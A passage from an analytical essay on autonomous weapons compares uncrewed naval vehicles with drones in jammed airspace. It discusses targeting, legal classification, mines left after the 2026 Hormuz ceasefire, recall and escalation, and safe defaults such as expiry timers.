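Lack of attention must have helped too. Hardly anyone sees a weapon moored in deep water, and CAPTOR seems never to have been fired in a war. A clean record under those conditions is weak evidence of how well it would have chosen targets. Sparrow and Lucas expect opinion to change dramatically the first time an autonomous weapon hits a commercial or passenger ship.

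If the lack of civilian targets explains most of the tolerance for CAPTOR, its closest equivalent in the air is an interceptor, such as Ukraine's Octopus, that attacks only drones in closed airspace. A drone that attacks vehicles along a road is more like a contact mine, because civilians also use the road.

### How far jammed airspace resembles the sea

The table compares four places where a vehicle might lose its link. The speeds are rough figures for a small submersible, a small attack drone and a ground robot.

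| | Deep ocean | Busy strait | Air over a front line | Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Almost none below the surface | Many ships and crews | Few in the air, some on the ground | Many |
| Vehicle's speed | 2 metres per second | 2 metres per second | 40 metres per second | 2 metres per second |
| Time to cover 2 kilometres | 17 minutes | 17 minutes | 50 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Why there is no link | Seawater, or a choice to stay quiet | Seawater, or a choice to stay quiet | Jamming, terrain or choice | Jamming, buildings or choice |

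The two columns for the sea differ greatly in their first row. Experts often call the sea "uncluttered", but UNIDIR compares it to outer space, which is mostly empty but has a few crowded orbits that everyone wants to use. ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026) reports that 80% of world trade travels by sea. Much of it passes through straits that navies also want to control.

Sparrow and Lucas think machines will identify targets more easily at sea than on land, because there are fewer targets and because sonar and radar distinguish warships from civilian vessels fairly well. Some cases would still be hard at sea, and such cases are routine on land. A warship may belong to a neutral navy that uses the same class of ship as the enemy. A crew may surrender with flags or signal lights, or their ship may be too badly damaged to fight or to signal. A merchant ship may be carrying troops. A machine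 could not resolve these cases from a ship's sonar or radar signature alone, because the answer depends on what the ship has been doing.

A mine-hunting submersible can wait for approval, but an interceptor facing a mass attack can't. This is a reason to let the interceptor act alone that doesn't depend on naval tradition. However, the speed of the attack also leaves less time to correct a mistake, which counts against autonomy.

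The underwater case differs most from air and land in why the link is missing. Seawater blocks radio everywhere, all the time. A jammer covers a limited area, reveals its position by transmitting, and can be destroyed. A drone can sometimes climb out of the interference, turn back, use another aircraft as a relay or trail a fibre-optic cable. These options add expense, reduce range or sacrifice surprise, and in heavy fighting none of them may be available. But when an air force says it had no choice but to do without a link, it will often have had alternatives and rejected them because of these drawbacks.

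### When silence is a choice

Even under water, navies often choose not to communicate with a vehicle, to protect it from detection and interference. UNIDIR calls the greatest advantage of such vehicles "ultimately the factor of greatest concern", because owners who can't reach a vehicle will struggle to obey the law of war and answer for what it does.

Sparrow and Lucas describe an argument that navies may have to give up some of this silence. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to their own people. An uncrewed submersible has nobody on board, so its owners might have to make it surface, use active sonar or ask for permission before it attacks, even if that reveals its position. In the strongest version of the argument, a fully autonomous attack would always be unethical.

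One reply is that the vehicle has military value in itself, and another is that other sailors may depend on it surviving. Both are reasonable for a costly submersible that protects a fleet, but they are much less convincing for a $400 attack drone that its army expects to lose. The original argument would require such a drone to climb into view of the enemy if that would get it a link.

### A vessel or a weapon

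The duties of an armed uncrewed vehicle depend on whether it counts as a vessel or a weapon. Sparrow and Lucas illustrate this with a ship that surrenders. If a submarine has already fired a torpedo when the enemy ship surrenders, the sinking is a tragedy but not a crime, whereas firing on a ship that has clearly surrendered is a war crime. A vehicle classed as a weapon would therefore need a lawful launch, and the person who launched it would be responsible for it, while a vehicle classed as a vessel would itself have to detect the surrender.

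An armed submersible that counts as a vessel might also be required to help shipwrecked sailors, as other vessels are. A large one could carry inflatable rafts or emergency beacons, whereas a cruise missile isn't expected to rescue anyone. Sparrow and Lucas are less comfortable calling the vehicle a weapon when days pass between launch and attack, because the person who launched it then knows much less about its target.

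The label also affects where a vehicle may go and what it may do. Nasu and Letts explain that only warships may search merchant ships, enforce a blockade or otherwise exercise the rights of a belligerent at sea. Ships may pass peacefully through another country's coastal waters, but mines and torpedoes have no such right. A navy would benefit from treating a vehicle as a ship in peacetime, to gain the right of passage, and as a torpedo in war, to avoid a ship's duties, but other states would have good reason to object.

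Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must be under the command of a commissioned officer and manned by a crew under military discipline. The US Navy's legal handbook says that neither has to be on board. *From technology to law* disagrees about the crew, and concludes that uncrewed armed craft are weapons. It accepts that an officer can command from a distance, but not that software deciding alone can replace the officer, since software can't hold a commission. Nasu and Letts think the drafters of the 1907 definition never considered a warship without people, and that whether an uncrewed craft can be a warship will depend on what states do.

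Remote command seems a fair interpretation when the officer can give the vehicle orders. If a vehicle is out of contact for three weeks, the mission order is the only command it has during that time. An admiral may also be unable to reach a submerged submarine, but the submarine has an officer aboard, which is a large part of why people tolerated the lack of contact.

The same problem exists in the air. The University of Queensland's *Uncrewed military platforms* notes that a military aircraft must also be under the command of a member of the armed forces and be able to obey a summons to land. A drone with its radio jammed or switched off can't receive one. Writing about torpedoes, Nasu and Letts suggest that a craft's classification may depend on whether its designers meant it to be used once or recovered. That test would make a CCA that flies home an aircraft and a one-way attack drone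 a weapon.

### After the ceasefire

Crewed ships have fought after a war was over. In June 1815, six months after British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty, the American sloop *Peacock* met the brig *Nautilus* near Java. The brig's commander said the war had ended, but the American captain suspected a trick and opened fire. He captured the brig and returned it once he had seen proof of the peace. Nobody can pass such news to a vehicle that has no working link.

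Mines in the Strait of Hormuz caused a problem of this kind in 2026. The Indian Express' *Iran’s untraced mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that after the ceasefire in April, US officials said Iran couldn't find all the mines it had laid. NDTV Profit's *Iran Can't Find Its Own Mines In The Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Iran had laid them from small boats without keeping systematic records, and that some could drift. These accounts come largely from Iran's enemy, but Iran's foreign minister had promised passage subject to "technical limitations", which the US officials took to mean the mines.

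The US military announced in late August that the transit routes were clear, after four and a half months of work. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) contrasts this announcement with President Trump's claim about the whole strait and Iran's claim that only Iran knew where the mines were. Meanwhile, commercial ships largely avoided the waterway, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz*.

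Sparrow and Lucas predicted this kind of "chilling" effect for autonomous weapons, even very reliable ones, because shipping depends on whether crews are willing to sail. Hormuz is only partial evidence, since Iran had also attacked tankers with drones and missiles.

An armed vehicle that roams could be harder to find than a mine, because a record of where it started wouldn't show where it is. Sparrow and Lucas therefore want such weapons to make themselves harmless when instructed or after a set period. A timer is safer under water, where the instruction may never arrive. Aircraft already have a rough time limit, because a drone with an hour of battery can attack only within about an hour of takeoff, unless it can land beside a road, switch off its motors and wait.

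### Threatening with a vehicle that can't turn back

A government may sometimes want a vehicle it can't recall. In *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, Panter applies the standard idea from the study of crises that a threat is more credible if the side making it can't back down. Suppose a country sends armed boats at 5 metres per second towards a blockade 100 kilometres away, a trip of about five and a half hours. If nobody can call the boats back, the other side has to let them through or fire first.

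This works only if the other side believes it, and from the outside, a boat that ignores recall orders looks the same as one that would obey them. Panter points out that a government could claim it can't recall its boats while secretly keeping a way to do so. The other side might then assume a government is bluffing and refuse to back down, even when the boats really can't turn back. Those boats will still arrive even if the two governments reach a deal after three hours.

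A recall code or an expiry time makes a vehicle safer but weakens it as a threat. In a crisis, the government therefore has a motive to remove these features, or at least to deny that they exist.

It may also be unclear whether an autonomous boat rammed a patrol ship because its owner ordered the attack, failed to foresee it or lost control of the software. Panter notes that more autonomy makes it easier to blame the programming and harder to tell what anyone intended in a particular case. UNIDIR warns that an accidental attack during a tense peacetime could provoke retaliation.

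Many naval officers expect uncrewed vehicles to calm crises, because nobody dies when one is lost. The United States didn't respond with force when Iran shot down a Global Hawk in 2019, or when Russian fighters brought down a Reaper over the Black Sea in 2023. Panter argues that the same belief may tempt states to send such vehicles closer to an enemy, who could mistake them for the start of an attack. He also warns against applying lessons from the air wholesale to the sea, because the vehicles, their endurance and their surroundings differ. These differences are equally a reason for caution in applying lessons from the sea to the air.

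### What carries over

CAPTOR is a precedent for a narrow permission to attack submarines from a fixed position in deep water. An air force that wants its drones to choose targets on their own has to justify this using the drones' own targets, surroundings and test results. Approval may also spread without this justification. UNIDIR notes that at least one highly automated naval weapon, the Aegis air-defence system, already has a land version, and expects that other weapons proven at sea may also be used in other environments.

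The methods of writing orders transfer much better. Underwater planners have to assume that they can't correct a vehicle on its way, so they give it time limits and instructions for what to do if something fails. A drone that may be jammed needs these too, along with instructions for losing its link and its position together, which may happen in the middle of a task that depends on both. A submersible loses satellite navigation on every dive and is built to work without it.

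The rules of 1907 are a good model for safe defaults. An armed drone could disarm when it leaves its area, loses its target or can no longer determine its position, much as an anchored mine must when it breaks loose. But making a weapon harmless is harder over land. A torpedo that misses can sink to the bottom, while a drone that abandons its mission comes down in somebody's field with its explosive still on board. The order should include a place to land or crash, and the army needs a record of it so that someone can collect the drone.

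Reviewing a mission afterwards is just as useful in the air, but harder to arrange. REMUS returns with its data, whereas a one-way attack drone destroys its data when it succeeds. The army would need to have the drone transmit what it can before the link fails, or send a second drone to film the strike. A survey crew can also repeat a dive, but a wrongful strike cannot be undone, so reviewing it can only improve later orders.
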